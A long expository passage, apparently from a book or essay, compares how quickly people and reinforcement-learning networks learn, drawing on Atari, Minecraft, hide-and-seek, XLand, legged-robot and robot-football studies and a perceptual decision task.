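After two hours the improved network was barely better than random play, while both researchers came near the tester's average in about five minutes. That difference is too large for chance to explain, even though the researchers' scores come from single sessions of an informal trial and two people who study learning are not a typical sample. Lake and colleagues suggest that a person quickly works out what kinds of object there are, how they interact and what the game is for. The scoring also helped DQN, since every white floe earns points. Without those points,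 it would have had to build a whole igloo by accident before receiving any reward for building one.

They also listed goals that a person could adopt with little or no further practice, such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by only a little, or touching every floe exactly once. DQN's values all concern the ordinary score, so a new goal would require new training. They expected a change in the objects' colours to be just as damaging, but did not report testing this.

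One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because a person comes to Frostbite after years of related problems and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed that this was their point. People never start from scratch, so in their view a machine must also bring earlier knowledge to new problems if it is to learn as people do. They took no position on whether that knowledge is innate or learned. The Frostbite scores could not show how much of the difference between people and DQN came from earlier knowledge, because nobody had tested people without it.

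### The same game in disguise

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) redrew a game so that its appearance no longer helped players. They first designed a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and carries it to a door. They then made versions with different pictures or controls but the same layout, reward and shortest solution. Each version had its own group of 120 players, who were recruited online and not told the goal.

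| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
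| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| All the visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Two other versions changed the game's physics or controls. Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, and reversing the arrow keys each raised the average time to about three minutes.

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but when both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The decoys had the largest single effect. They kept players from relying on a very general piece of knowledge, that anything standing out from the background is worth investigating. Knowing what keys and ladders are for mattered less. With every visual clue hidden, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up before finishing that the researchers more than doubled the pay.

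The game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested a network on a smaller one. The network received an extra reward for curiosity, which encouraged it to explore when the game gave no points. On the original version of the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the network about 4 million. New textures that hid what things were raised the number for people to about 6,500, while the network still needed about 4 million. In further tests, hiding the meaning of objects, adding decoys or disguising the platforms did not significantly affect the network's performance.

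Only one disguised version of the game slowed the network, which needed nearly twice as many actions when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. The likely reason is that the network uses convolution, which treats similar patterns alike even before training. Its designers had therefore built in one of the expectations that people bring to a game.

Each of these network results is an average of the five runs that succeeded, which is too few to rule out a modest effect. The researchers did not test the network with altered gravity or reversed keys. Reversing the keys should make no difference on average, because no output of a random network starts out tied to a direction.

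The experiment is strong evidence that earlier knowledge makes people fast, but it does not show that this knowledge accounts for the whole difference. In the smaller game, people pressed about 3,000 keys a minute. At that rate, they would press about 60,000 keys in 20 minutes on the fully disguised version, far fewer than the network's 4 million on an easier game. However, the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually moves a character left, and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they themselves found the game extremely hard, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

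Earlier knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did, because it found prizes by chance that were hidden in the empty space.

### Human scores after two hours

Later systems easily beat the tester at Frostbite when they had as much play as DQN. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists scores at 200 million frames of 17,087 for MuZero and 41,888 for its own system, DreamerV3. "Human level" here still means the level of one tester after two hours of practice, and the record the paper lists for Frostbite is 454,830, more than ten times DreamerV3's score. DreamerV3 also scored well below the tester on Montezuma's Revenge, with 1,852 points against 4,753,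 and scored zero on Pitfall.

The amount of play needed has fallen too. Atari 100k, a widely used test of sample efficiency, covers 26 games and allows 400,000 frames of each, or about two hours. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero whose median score across these games was slightly above the human score. DQN had used almost 500 times as much play.

Much of this gain comes from more computation on each frame. On Atari 100k, DreamerV3 trains on each stored step 128 times on average, four times as often as in the longer Atari runs. It also trains on sequences that its world model generates. Two hours of play can therefore involve far more than two hours of practice, although a person may also go over a game in their head between attempts.

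EfficientZero's result shows that a network can start from random weights and match a person's score after the same amount of playing time. It does not show that the network learns as fast as a person, because the researchers chose the tester's two-hour limit and the Frostbite players did well in minutes. The result is also a median, so the network could have scored below the tester on nearly half of the 26 games, which do not include Montezuma's Revenge. Hafner and colleagues add that EfficientZero restarted levels early to make its experience more varied, which complicates comparison with other programs.

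The benchmark doesn't measure whether learning one game helps a network learn the next, because each game has its own network that starts from random weights. A person who had played 25 Atari games would probably start the next with some idea of what to try. The score also doesn't show whether the network could cope with redrawn objects or lose on purpose.

### Practice in imagined sequences

Atari games fit on one screen or a few, and many award points every few seconds. In Minecraft, by contrast, the player explores a three-dimensional world of blocks, different in every game, and makes tools from what they collect. Finding a diamond requires making a series of these tools and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. Earlier programs had found diamonds only with the help of human recordings or a specially designed series of lessons. DreamerV3, whose results appeared in *Nature* in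 2025, was the first to find them without either.

DreamerV3 has three parts that learn together. One, the world model, compresses each image into a short code and keeps a running memory of what has happened. From that memory and the chosen action, it predicts the next code, the reward and whether the game will continue. It also learns to reconstruct the image from the code, so it learns about the surroundings even when nothing earns a reward. MuZero, by contrast, trains its hidden states only to predict reward, value and moves. DreamerV3's performance fell much more when Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction task from shaping the codes than when they stopped the reward and value predictions from shaping them.

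The other two parts are an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the total reward to come. They learn from imagined sequences. The program takes a situation from its stored experience, the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and this repeats for about 15 steps. For each step, the critic's target is

R = r + γ[(1 − λ)v' + λR'],

where *r* is the predicted reward, *v'* is the critic's value for the next imagined situation, and *R'* is the same target calculated one step later. DreamerV3 sets γ to 0.997 and λ to 0.95.

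Suppose an imagined sequence ends in a situation to which the critic assigns a value of 10, and no step earns a reward. The target for the last step is 0.997 × 10 = 9.97. If the critic assigns a value of 4 to the situation just before the last step, the target for the previous step is 0.997 × (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 9.97), or about 9.64. The one-step method from the hallway example would have given 0.997 × 4, or about 3.99. The value at the end of the sequence therefore affects the targets for all the earlier steps at once. The actor then makes an action more likely if its target was higher than the critic's estimate. In the real game, the actor picks an action without searching ahead, unlike AlphaZero or MuZero.

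Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second here, so 15 imagined steps last less than a second. The critic has to estimate any rewards after that. The discount limits those estimates too, because a reward loses half its value with about every 12 seconds of delay. A diamond 20 minutes away would count for almost nothing. DreamerV3 could learn the task only because other rewards came sooner.

### What the diamond result required

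Hafner and colleagues took those rewards from an earlier competition. The program receives +1 the first time in each game that it obtains each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. These rewards guide the program towards a diamond in steps, but it still has to discover how to make each item and how many of each it needs. It also loses 0.01 for each heart of health lost and regains 0.01 for each one restored.

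The researchers simplified the controls too. A single action crafts an item, and a jump continues for the required time after one key press. The program can break blocks without holding a key down for long, which it would rarely manage because it chooses its actions partly at random. Besides the image, the program receives exact counts of everything it carries and a list of what it has obtained so far.

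DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in each of its ten training runs within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of continuous play at 20 steps a second. By the end of training, it still found a diamond in only 0.4% of games, or one in 250. A game lasts up to 30 minutes, so finding a diamond could take up to 125 hours of play on average.

Three other learning algorithms had the same rewards and the same modified game, and none found a diamond, so the simplifications do not explain DreamerV3's lead over them. The simplifications still qualify the claim that DreamerV3 learned from scratch. It used no human examples, but people had broken the task into steps and removed some of the hardest parts of the controls.

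DreamerV3 used the same settings for Minecraft as for more than 150 other tasks, from Atari to simulated robots. In tests on two tasks other than Minecraft, its networks ranged from 12 million to 400 million weights. The larger ones scored higher and needed less experience, even though one might expect a network with more weights to need more data to set them.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, which returned to human data. It learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings by paid players, without practising in the game itself. A world model learned from the recordings how the game responds to actions, and the agent then practised inside that model. Avoiding practice in the real environment matters for robots, which can break things while they learn, but Dreamer 4 relied on human play instead of learning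 alone. It also needed more hours of recordings than the roughly 1,400 hours DreamerV3 spent playing. Systems first trained on human text achieved the leading 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions.

### An adult or an infant?

Experiments with animals also link fast learning to earlier learning. In a typical study, an animal learns which choice earns a reward, and the experimenter then changes the rule without any signal. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) reports that animals often need only a couple of trials to learn even a completely new rule, and that their performance tends to jump suddenly instead of rising gradually. The animals rely on parts of the task they already know, usually because they were taught those parts one at a time in several stages of training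 before the experiment. Counting only the trials after the rule change therefore leaves out most of what made the learning fast.

People reuse knowledge across a wider range of situations. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives the example of someone who can guess what a bowl will do because they know what cups do. Lange and Kording see this reuse as one reason people can act sensibly in new situations. They also point to promising results from programs that explore a game by forming and testing hypotheses about how it works.

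Durstewitz and colleagues also attribute networks' slow learning to gradient descent, which changes weights in small steps over many repetitions, while a brain can store a single experience permanently. If they are right, a network with all of an adult's knowledge might still learn a new game slowly.

An adult is therefore a poor comparison for a network that starts from random weights. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience, more than 120 times DQN's 924 hours of Frostbite. Little of that experience was specific to Frostbite, but much of it involved objects that move, block the way or cause harm. The adult looks far more efficient than the network if we ignore this experience and count only the minutes at the controls. But including all of it makes the network look better than it should, because most of those hours taught the adult other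 things.

An infant is a closer match for a network that starts from random weights, but still not an exact one. By two months, as Lake and colleagues note, infants expect objects to hold together, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through one another. At eight waking hours a day, they have had only about 500 hours to learn this, and evolution may have supplied part of it. Infants also cannot play Frostbite, so their learning cannot be compared directly with the network's. A better test would first give a network something like a child's experience, then measure how long it takes to learn an unfamiliar game. If it learned in minutes, experience would explain most of the difference between people and DQN. If it still needed hundreds of hours, the learning method or what infants have at birth would be a more likely explanation.

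## Simulated worlds with many tasks and opponents

A network trained only on Frostbite has no chance to learn anything else. Researchers can give it broader experience in a simulated world that keeps producing new problems, either because its opponents improve or because a program generates new tasks. They call this an automatic curriculum, or autocurriculum, because no person plans the sequence of problems. At the AI company OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) relied on opponents that improved as they played hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). DeepMind relied mainly on generated tasks, in a world called XLand. Both groups wanted to know whether networks would develop behaviour that nobody had specified.

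### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an area with randomly placed walls, boxes and ramps. A player can move, grab an object and lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers cannot move during a preparation phase. After that, the hiders receive +1 at each step if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Players lose reward for straying too far from the play area, but they receive no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

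The networks started from random weights and learned by self-play. Six stages followed, and each new strategy defeated the one before it.

| Episodes so far | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders | Move boxes together and lock them to form a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp against the shelter and climb in |
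| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps far away before building |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box as well before building |

The reward for each strategy depended on what the other team was doing. While the hiders only ran, seekers could do well by chasing them and had little use for ramps. Once the hiders stayed in locked shelters, the seekers received −1 at almost every step. A seeker that happened to get over the wall with a ramp then received far more reward than usual, so training reinforced the use of ramps. Once seekers could get into shelters this way, hiders that had moved the ramps away began to do better than those that had not. The hiders learned this defence in only 10 million more episodes, probably because they could already move and lock objects.

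One team's gain is always the other's loss, so the average reward doesn't show whether both teams are improving or neither is. OpenAI makes this point in its post on the experiment and proposes testing the players on other tasks instead.

The seekers first rode on boxes after more than 5,000 times as many rounds as the 73,000 a child would play in ten years at twenty rounds a day. The experiment included no human players, so it doesn't show whether people would find the same strategies or how quickly.

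### Little transfer to new tasks

Baker and colleagues next trained the hide-and-seek network on five new tasks in a similar world. Three tested memory and two tested building. In one memory task, the player had to find a box, lock it and return to its starting point. For comparison, they also trained one network from random weights and another that had previously earned reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

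The hide-and-seek network did modestly better than both on three of the five tasks. According to OpenAI, the earlier training did not drastically improve its performance or speed of learning. The network could place boxes precisely when building a shelter during a game, but a small amount of further training was not enough for it to use that skill elsewhere. The researchers suspected that the skill was too entangled with hide-and-seek to separate easily, and they expected more varied environments to help.

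### How XLand generates and selects tasks

DeepMind designed XLand for variety and described it in *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). The accompanying paper, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), describes training a single network on 700,000 different games.

An XLand task combines a three-dimensional world, a goal for each player and, usually, other players. A program arranges the floors and ramps and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. It builds goals from simple relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold", so one goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. A player earns a reward at each step that its goal is met. Hide-and-seek needs only two such goals, one for the seeker to see the hider and one for the hider to stay unseen.

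Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the network anything. Before using a task, the system therefore runs it ten times with the current network and ten times with a player that acts at random. A task lasts 900 steps, so the highest possible score is 900. With one set of example thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give, the system keeps the task only if

- the random player averages less than 5
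- the network beats the random player by at least 2 every time
- the network never scores more than 450.

As the network improves, it starts to score above 450 on tasks that were once difficult for it, and harder tasks replace them. The thresholds also change during training. Several networks train side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one network is clearly doing worse than another, a copy of the better one, with slightly altered settings, replaces it.

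Training ran for five generations, and each after the first began by imitating the best network from the previous one. In the first two generations, a player earned reward for making its goal true, then false, then true again, which encouraged it to keep changing its surroundings. When Stooke and colleagues removed both this scheme and the selection of tasks, a network starting from random weights learned no meaningful policy, so reward and a varied world were not enough on their own.

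The final network earned some reward on every test task that a person could complete. This standard is low, since a single successful step out of 900 counts, but the tasks were new to the network. About 30 minutes of further training on a new task often raised its score greatly, while a network trained from scratch on the same task often failed completely. The final network also transferred much better than the hide-and-seek network, plausibly because its training was more varied, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

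In one test, the network had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation it had never met in training. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab with a device that holds objects still for five seconds, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues considered whether it was looking for a hidden ramp, but also suggested that it might move objects around whenever it had no better response. One successful episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

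### Learning within a few attempts

The XLand network was mainly a test of how well a fixed policy handles a new task on the first attempt. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network could improve over several attempts. They trained their network, AdA (for "adaptive agent"), in a new version of XLand with rules that a player may have to discover.

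Each rule has a condition and a result. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The task can hide all or part of a rule. In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but there is none at the start. The player has to find out which pair of objects creates the cube when brought together and which pair destroys objects the player needs.

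AdA gets several attempts, or trials, of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after every trial, but AdA's memory carries over. This memory records the activity of the network's units at earlier steps. It usually covers about 1,800 steps, or four minutes, the length of six 40-second trials. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, selects relevant parts of the record and combines them with the current image to choose an action.

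The same weights can produce different behaviour in the second trial because the record now includes the first. Gradient descent adjusted those weights during training to increase reward over whole series of trials, so it favoured weights that made good use of the record. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn.

Suppose one of two pairs of objects is the right one, each is equally likely, and a wrong choice ruins the trial. A player without memory succeeds in three of six trials on average. A player with memory also has an even chance in the first trial, but it then knows the answer and succeeds in the other five, for an average of 5.5. Training on many tasks like this rewards a general method of trying something, remembering the result and acting on it. In Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried combinations in its early trials and, once it had found the solution,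 collected the right objects more efficiently.

Bauer and colleagues also changed how the system selected tasks. Their best method keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, meaning the gap between AdA's score and the best score it could get. Sometimes AdA trains on a task from the archive. At other times the system tests a new random task, which replaces the lowest-ranked task in the archive if the new one has higher estimated regret. AdA adapted much better with this method than with randomly chosen tasks. The tasks also became more complex over time, although the method did not directly select for complexity.

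### AdA and human players

The evaluation of AdA comes close to the test that the Frostbite comparison lacked, because AdA gains broad experience before it faces an unfamiliar task. Bauer and colleagues wrote 30 such tasks by hand, kept them out of training and also gave them to 100 people. These participants first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how XLand generally works. Each person then played each test task for a single set of one, two, three, five or eight trials, since a person can't forget a task and start again.

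The median scores of both AdA and the people rose with more trials. On most tasks, AdA improved at least as quickly as the people, especially over the first few trials. But it failed some tasks that people could solve. One of these, Spacer Tool, requires the player to use one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. People failed some tasks that AdA solved, probably because these needed precise control.

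The comparison is more informative about the speed of improvement than about overall skill. Some people reported a delay between their actions and the screen, which may have lowered their scores. Bauer and colleagues measured scores relative to those of a version of AdA that had trained on the test tasks. They also used results on the hand-written tasks to choose the training settings for their best network. AdA itself never trained on those tasks, but choosing the settings this way may have favoured it.

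Before the test, AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is about 420 years of continuous play at its 7.5 decisions a second. The people had their practice tasks and a lifetime of handling real objects. During the test, AdA avoided the slowness of gradient descent by storing new information in its memory instead of its weights. It needed the simulated practice to learn to do this, and its test tasks had the same controls, physics and kinds of goal as its training tasks.

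A version of AdA trained with up to six trials stopped improving after about 13. When Bauer and colleagues trained with up to 24 trials and extended the memory, it kept improving in sessions of more than half an hour. A demonstration in the first trial also helped AdA, which had never trained with demonstrations, but its next attempt was not as good as the demonstration.

### Larger networks and more tasks

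Baker and colleagues' usual hide-and-seek network had only about 1.6 million weights, so humanlike strategies did not require a large network. Size helped more with adapting to new tasks in XLand. Bauer and colleagues varied AdA's transformer from 6 million to 265 million weights, with up to 533 million in the whole network. Larger versions scored higher, and size helped most when they had more trials and on the tasks where AdA did worst. For a given amount of computing, though, the largest version was not always the best, because it needed more computing for every step.

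The largest network did badly when it learned alone from random weights, and a much smaller one with 23 million weights in its transformer easily beat it. The large network outperformed the small one when it spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly from the small network's choices. The small network had also started from random weights and received no human examples, so the whole process still began from scratch. Even a network the same size as its teacher did better than one that trained alone for the same total number of steps. Bauer and colleagues suspect that early training leaves a network with poor internal representations that are hard to replace later.

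Training on a larger, more varied pool of tasks also raised scores on new tasks. One set of networks trained on 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and another trained on 25 billion tasks, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. The larger pool helped the larger network more, which suggests that a large network is more likely than a small one to learn solutions that work only on the tasks in a small pool. Increasing network size also helped less when the tasks were too simple. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run for each setting, though Bauer and colleagues report that repeated runs varied little.

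### How far the strategies were emergent

Both groups call some of their networks' behaviour emergent. The description is fair if it means that nobody programmed or directly rewarded the strategies. It would be misleading if it implied that the designers had no influence on them, because the designers made many of the strategies possible and some of them likely.

| What the designers supplied | Behaviour it favoured |
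|---|---|
| Locks that the other team cannot undo | Secure shelters, and ramps that stay out of use |
| A preparation phase in hide-and-seek | Building before the search begins |
| Ramps that reach the top of a wall | Climbing into shelters |
| Movement that works even off the ground | Riding on boxes |
| A device that freezes objects in XLand | Fixing a slab in place as a ramp |
| Hidden rules and harmful combinations in AdA's tasks | Careful trial and error |
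| Repeated trials in the same world | Refining a solution once found |
| A shared goal for two players | Dividing the work |

Bauer and colleagues say they added harmful combinations to discourage AdA from triggering every rule it could. Baker and colleagues gave the hide-and-seek players the positions of visible objects as numbers, so the players did not have to find them in an image. During training, the players' value estimates could also use information about objects and players hidden from them, and the full sequence of strategies depended on this information. Fewer of those strategies appeared when the researchers made the starting arrangements less varied. The XLand network's designers built one of its components around the logical structure of the goals.

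Defenders can reply that making a strategy possible is different from programming it. The networks received no direct reward for building shelters, and OpenAI reports strategies that the researchers "did not know our environment supported". Baker and colleagues also trained other networks in the same world with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and these moved objects around without apparent purpose. The boxes, ramps and locks were therefore not enough to produce shelters, and competition between the teams was a large part of the cause.

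This reply is convincing about the particular strategies, but it does not show that such a process can keep producing new ones. Baker and colleagues themselves thought their game allowed only a limited range of strategies and would probably not go beyond the six stages. AdA's failure on Spacer Tool is evidence of a similar limit. It learned flexible trial and error, which its tasks constantly rewarded, but did not learn to use objects in a way that its tasks hardly ever required. People can often see that one object might push another without having practised it in the same setting, perhaps because they have already practised it in everyday life.

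### Open-ended training in 2025 and 2026

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, an automatic curriculum method first presented in 2022. MAESTRO chooses the environment and the opponent together, because an opponent may be easy in one environment and difficult in another. It looks for pairs on which the learner falls well short of what it could achieve. Its tests included human-designed laser-tag levels and racing circuits that the learner had not seen.

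Other recent work generates tasks that are useful outside a game. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates tasks in which agents discover machine-learning algorithms. *Endless Terminals* (2026) generates tasks for agents that operate a computer by typing commands, and discards about half of the candidates because a strong language model fails them in all 16 attempts. Training on the rest raised one model's success rate on new tasks from 10.7% to 53.3%. That model had already learned from human text, so its progress is little evidence of what a network can learn from random weights.

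Generated tasks have also helped reinforcement learning outside simulation. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) trained a single policy to race drones on many generated tracks, switching tasks according to the policy's progress. The policy then flew a real drone around unseen tracks without further training. This work goes further than AdA by operating in the physical world, but its range of tasks is much narrower because they are all races.

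## Learning to control a body

A player in XLand can fall off a ledge repeatedly without damage, but every fall wears a robot's motors and gears. A robot also gathers experience only in real time, its sensors are noisy, and its joints respond late. People learn under similar conditions, and some philosophers hold that cognition needs a body of this kind. Engineers can let a robot practise on its own hardware from the start, despite the slowness and wear, or train its network in a simulation and then copy the weights to the robot.

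### Learning to walk on the robot itself

In 2022, two groups at the University of California, Berkeley, each trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, to walk without any practice in simulation. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) used DreamerV3's predecessor, which also trains its policy on sequences from a learned world model. The policy set a target angle for each of the robot's 12 motors 20 times a second.

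The robot began on its back. It rolled onto its feet within 5 minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes after that, and was walking after about an hour. The researchers then repeatedly knocked it over with a pole. After 10 more minutes of learning, it could withstand light pushes and quickly get up after hard ones. A standard algorithm without a world model learned only to roll over. The published results cover a single training run, so they do not show how reliably the method works.

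Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a robot to walk in only about 20 minutes, without a world model. They updated the network's value estimates 20 times after each action, so about 20,000 actions produced roughly 400,000 updates. The robot learned to walk in all four runs on foam tiles, and also on a mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a deep layer of bark. In the bark, where its legs sank halfway, it learned to kick its front feet up and dig its way through.

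This is much faster than DQN, which trained on 924 hours of Frostbite. One reason is that the walking robots received a reward at every step and did not have to interpret images. Another is that the designers made the problem much easier.

Wu and colleagues' reward had five parts: one for an upright body, three for holding the hips, shoulders and knees as in a standing pose, and one for moving forward. Each part counted only after all the earlier parts had reached 0.7, so the reward guided the robot to roll over, then stand, then walk. A conventional controller converted the target angles into motor forces, and a filter removed jerky commands. People moved the robot when it reached the edge of the training area.

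Smith and colleagues used a simpler reward, which was highest when the robot moved forward at one to two times a target speed and included a small penalty for turning. An early version measured speed in the direction the robot's body was pointing. The robot learned to dive onto its head, because falling nose first counted as moving forward. The researchers then changed the reward to count only movement parallel to the ground.

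They also supplied a policy from an earlier project that got the robot up after a fall, whereas Wu and colleagues' robot had to learn to do this. They limited each joint to a range around a normal standing position. In simulation, a robot without this limit made no progress. They also used simulated tests to help choose the controller's settings and the learning algorithm, and the 20 minutes do not include the time spent on those tests.

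A child usually takes about a year to learn to walk, but has to balance a growing body on two legs while learning many other things. A foal walks within hours of birth, presumably because evolution has supplied most of the control it needs. The robots are somewhere between the two, and engineers rather than evolution gave them their head start.

Wu and colleagues also trained two robot arms to move objects between bins, using camera images and a reward only for grasping or releasing an object. After eight hours, one arm moved 2.5 objects a minute, close to the rate of three people operating the same arm with a joystick. Those people would have been much faster with their own hands. The arm also had help, since its gripper opened automatically above the correct bin.

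The other arm had trained after dark. When the sun rose and cast sharp shadows over the bins, its performance collapsed, and it needed about five more hours of training to recover. A person would probably have carried on working. Still, being able to recover gives the arm an advantage over a network whose weights no longer change.

### Robot football

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023; published in *Science Robotics* in 2024), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues instead trained entirely in simulation. Their humanoid robots, 51 centimetres tall with 20 motorised joints, played one-against-one football on a pitch of five metres by four.

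Training had two stages. In the first, one network learned to score against an untrained opponent that fell over almost immediately, and another learned to get up from the ground. In the second, a new network learned from both of them during full matches of self-play. Its training increased the quantity

(1 − λ)Q − λD,

where *Q* is the estimated future reward and *D* measures how far the new network's choice of action differs from its teacher's. The teacher is the scoring network when the robot is upright and the get-up network when it is not. While *Q* is below a threshold, λ rises towards 1 and the new network mostly imitates. Once *Q* passes the threshold, λ falls to 0 and the network learns from reward alone. It could therefore improve on its teachers and find its own ways of moving between the two skills.

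The separate skills were necessary. When Haarnoja and colleagues left them out and rewarded only goals, the simulated robots never learned to stand, and instead rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. When the researchers added a penalty for lying on the ground and small rewards for walking and approaching the ball, the robots got up but then stood still.

A simulation never matches a real robot exactly, so the researchers varied its physics at random. In each episode they changed the friction of the floor, shifted the joint angles by up to 2.9 degrees, delayed the sensor readings by 10 to 50 milliseconds and attached up to half a kilogram to the 3.5-kilogram robot. They also pushed the robot every one to three seconds. A network that works under all these conditions has a better chance of working on a real robot. When the researchers trained networks without the variation and the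 pushes, the real robot fell over every step or two and could not score.

The three networks practised for about 912 simulated days in total, which took ten days of computing. The researchers then copied the final weights to the robots without further training and compared the learned movements with those the manufacturer had programmed. They tuned the programmed walk and turn first to make the comparison fairer.

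| Skill on the real robot | Programmed | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (metres per second) | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Turning speed (degrees per second) | 41 | 163 |
| Time to get up (seconds) | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| Ball speed, kicking from a standing position (metres per second) | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Ball speed with a run-up (metres per second) | – | 2.77 |

When the robot had ten seconds to get up and score, it succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation. It got up and kicked the ball every time. These are large gains over one set of programmed movements, but they don't show how the robot compares with a person or with the best football robots.

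The network learned to walk, turn and kick, including a fast turn in which the robot spins on the corner of one foot. It also learned to defend. In all ten trials where a motionless opponent had the ball, the robot moved between the ball and its own goal before approaching. When the opponent was elsewhere, it went straight to the ball. Nobody programmed or directly rewarded this choice of route, though conceding a goal carried a large penalty.

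The researchers divided the task into two skills and set the rule for choosing a teacher. They took the key poses for getting up from the manufacturer's program, so the robot did not learn this movement entirely by itself. They rewarded it for staying upright and, after violent kicks had broken gears, penalized it for force on the knees. Fourteen cameras around the pitch tracked the ball and the opponent and sent their positions to the robot, so it did not have to find them by sight.

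The hardware still limited what the robots could do. Their hip joints worked loose, and their behaviour depended so strongly on the battery's charge that they could play for only five to ten minutes at a time. People also get tired and injured, but they adjust how they move. The football network could respond to a push or a fall, but its weights were fixed, so it could not learn to compensate for a loose hip.

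### How people and networks reach a decision

Walking speeds and goals measure how well a network performs, not whether it arrives at an action in the way a person does. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (Wispinski, Stone and colleagues, 2026) examines how individual decisions unfold, using a standard task from perception research. Some of the dots on a screen move together to the left or right while the others move randomly, and the player has to judge which way the coordinated dots are moving. The task is easy when most of the dots move together and hard when few do.

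Thirteen people answered by reaching for one of two targets. Ten networks, each with different random starting weights, did the same by controlling the shoulder and elbow of a simulated arm. The networks earned a reward for touching the correct target and a very small one for moving the hand forward. They were recurrent, meaning that some of a network's activity at one moment feeds into the next, so it can retain information from earlier inputs.

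Remembering earlier information helps because each frame is unreliable. The researchers' hand-written program chose correctly 80.3% of the time from one step of motion, 86.2% from two and 89.1% from three. Studies of monkeys and people suggest that the brain adds up such evidence over time, a process called evidence accumulation, and commits to a choice when the total reaches a threshold.

Both the people and the networks were faster and more accurate when the dots were easier to read. The people rated their confidence after each trial, and the researchers used each network's value estimate just before the touch as the equivalent measure. Both measures rose in a similar way as the task became easier. A network trained to predict reward should have a higher estimate when it is more likely to be right, so this similarity does not show that the networks felt confident.

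Both groups sometimes started towards one target and then switched to the other. These changes of mind were more common on hard trials, and they corrected more mistakes than they caused. The difference between corrections and new mistakes was clear for the people but only just statistically significant for the networks (p = 0.048 in a one-sided test).

Wispinski and colleagues tested the trade-off between speed and accuracy in separate networks, which answered with simulated eye movements by choosing "left", "right" or "wait" at each step. They trained these networks with different values of γ, the discount factor. With a higher γ, delayed rewards kept more of their value, and the networks responded more slowly and more accurately. The researchers compared this with data from a monkey whose trainers had rewarded either speed or accuracy, so the result does not show a match with the 13 people.

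The researchers also examined the recurrent units in the eye-movement networks. In about 73% of them, activity built up at a rate that depended on how strongly the dots moved together, as it does in part of the monkey's brain. They then removed two ingredients to test their effect.

- **Noise.** Networks that trained only on dots all moving the same way averaged about 80% when tested on noisy dots, no better than the program that used one step of motion. With clear dots, they had never needed to combine evidence.
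- **Recurrence.** Networks without recurrent connections learned the task faster and still had choices and response times much like those of the recurrent networks. But the build-up of evidence disappeared. They appeared to wait for a single strong burst of motion and respond to that.

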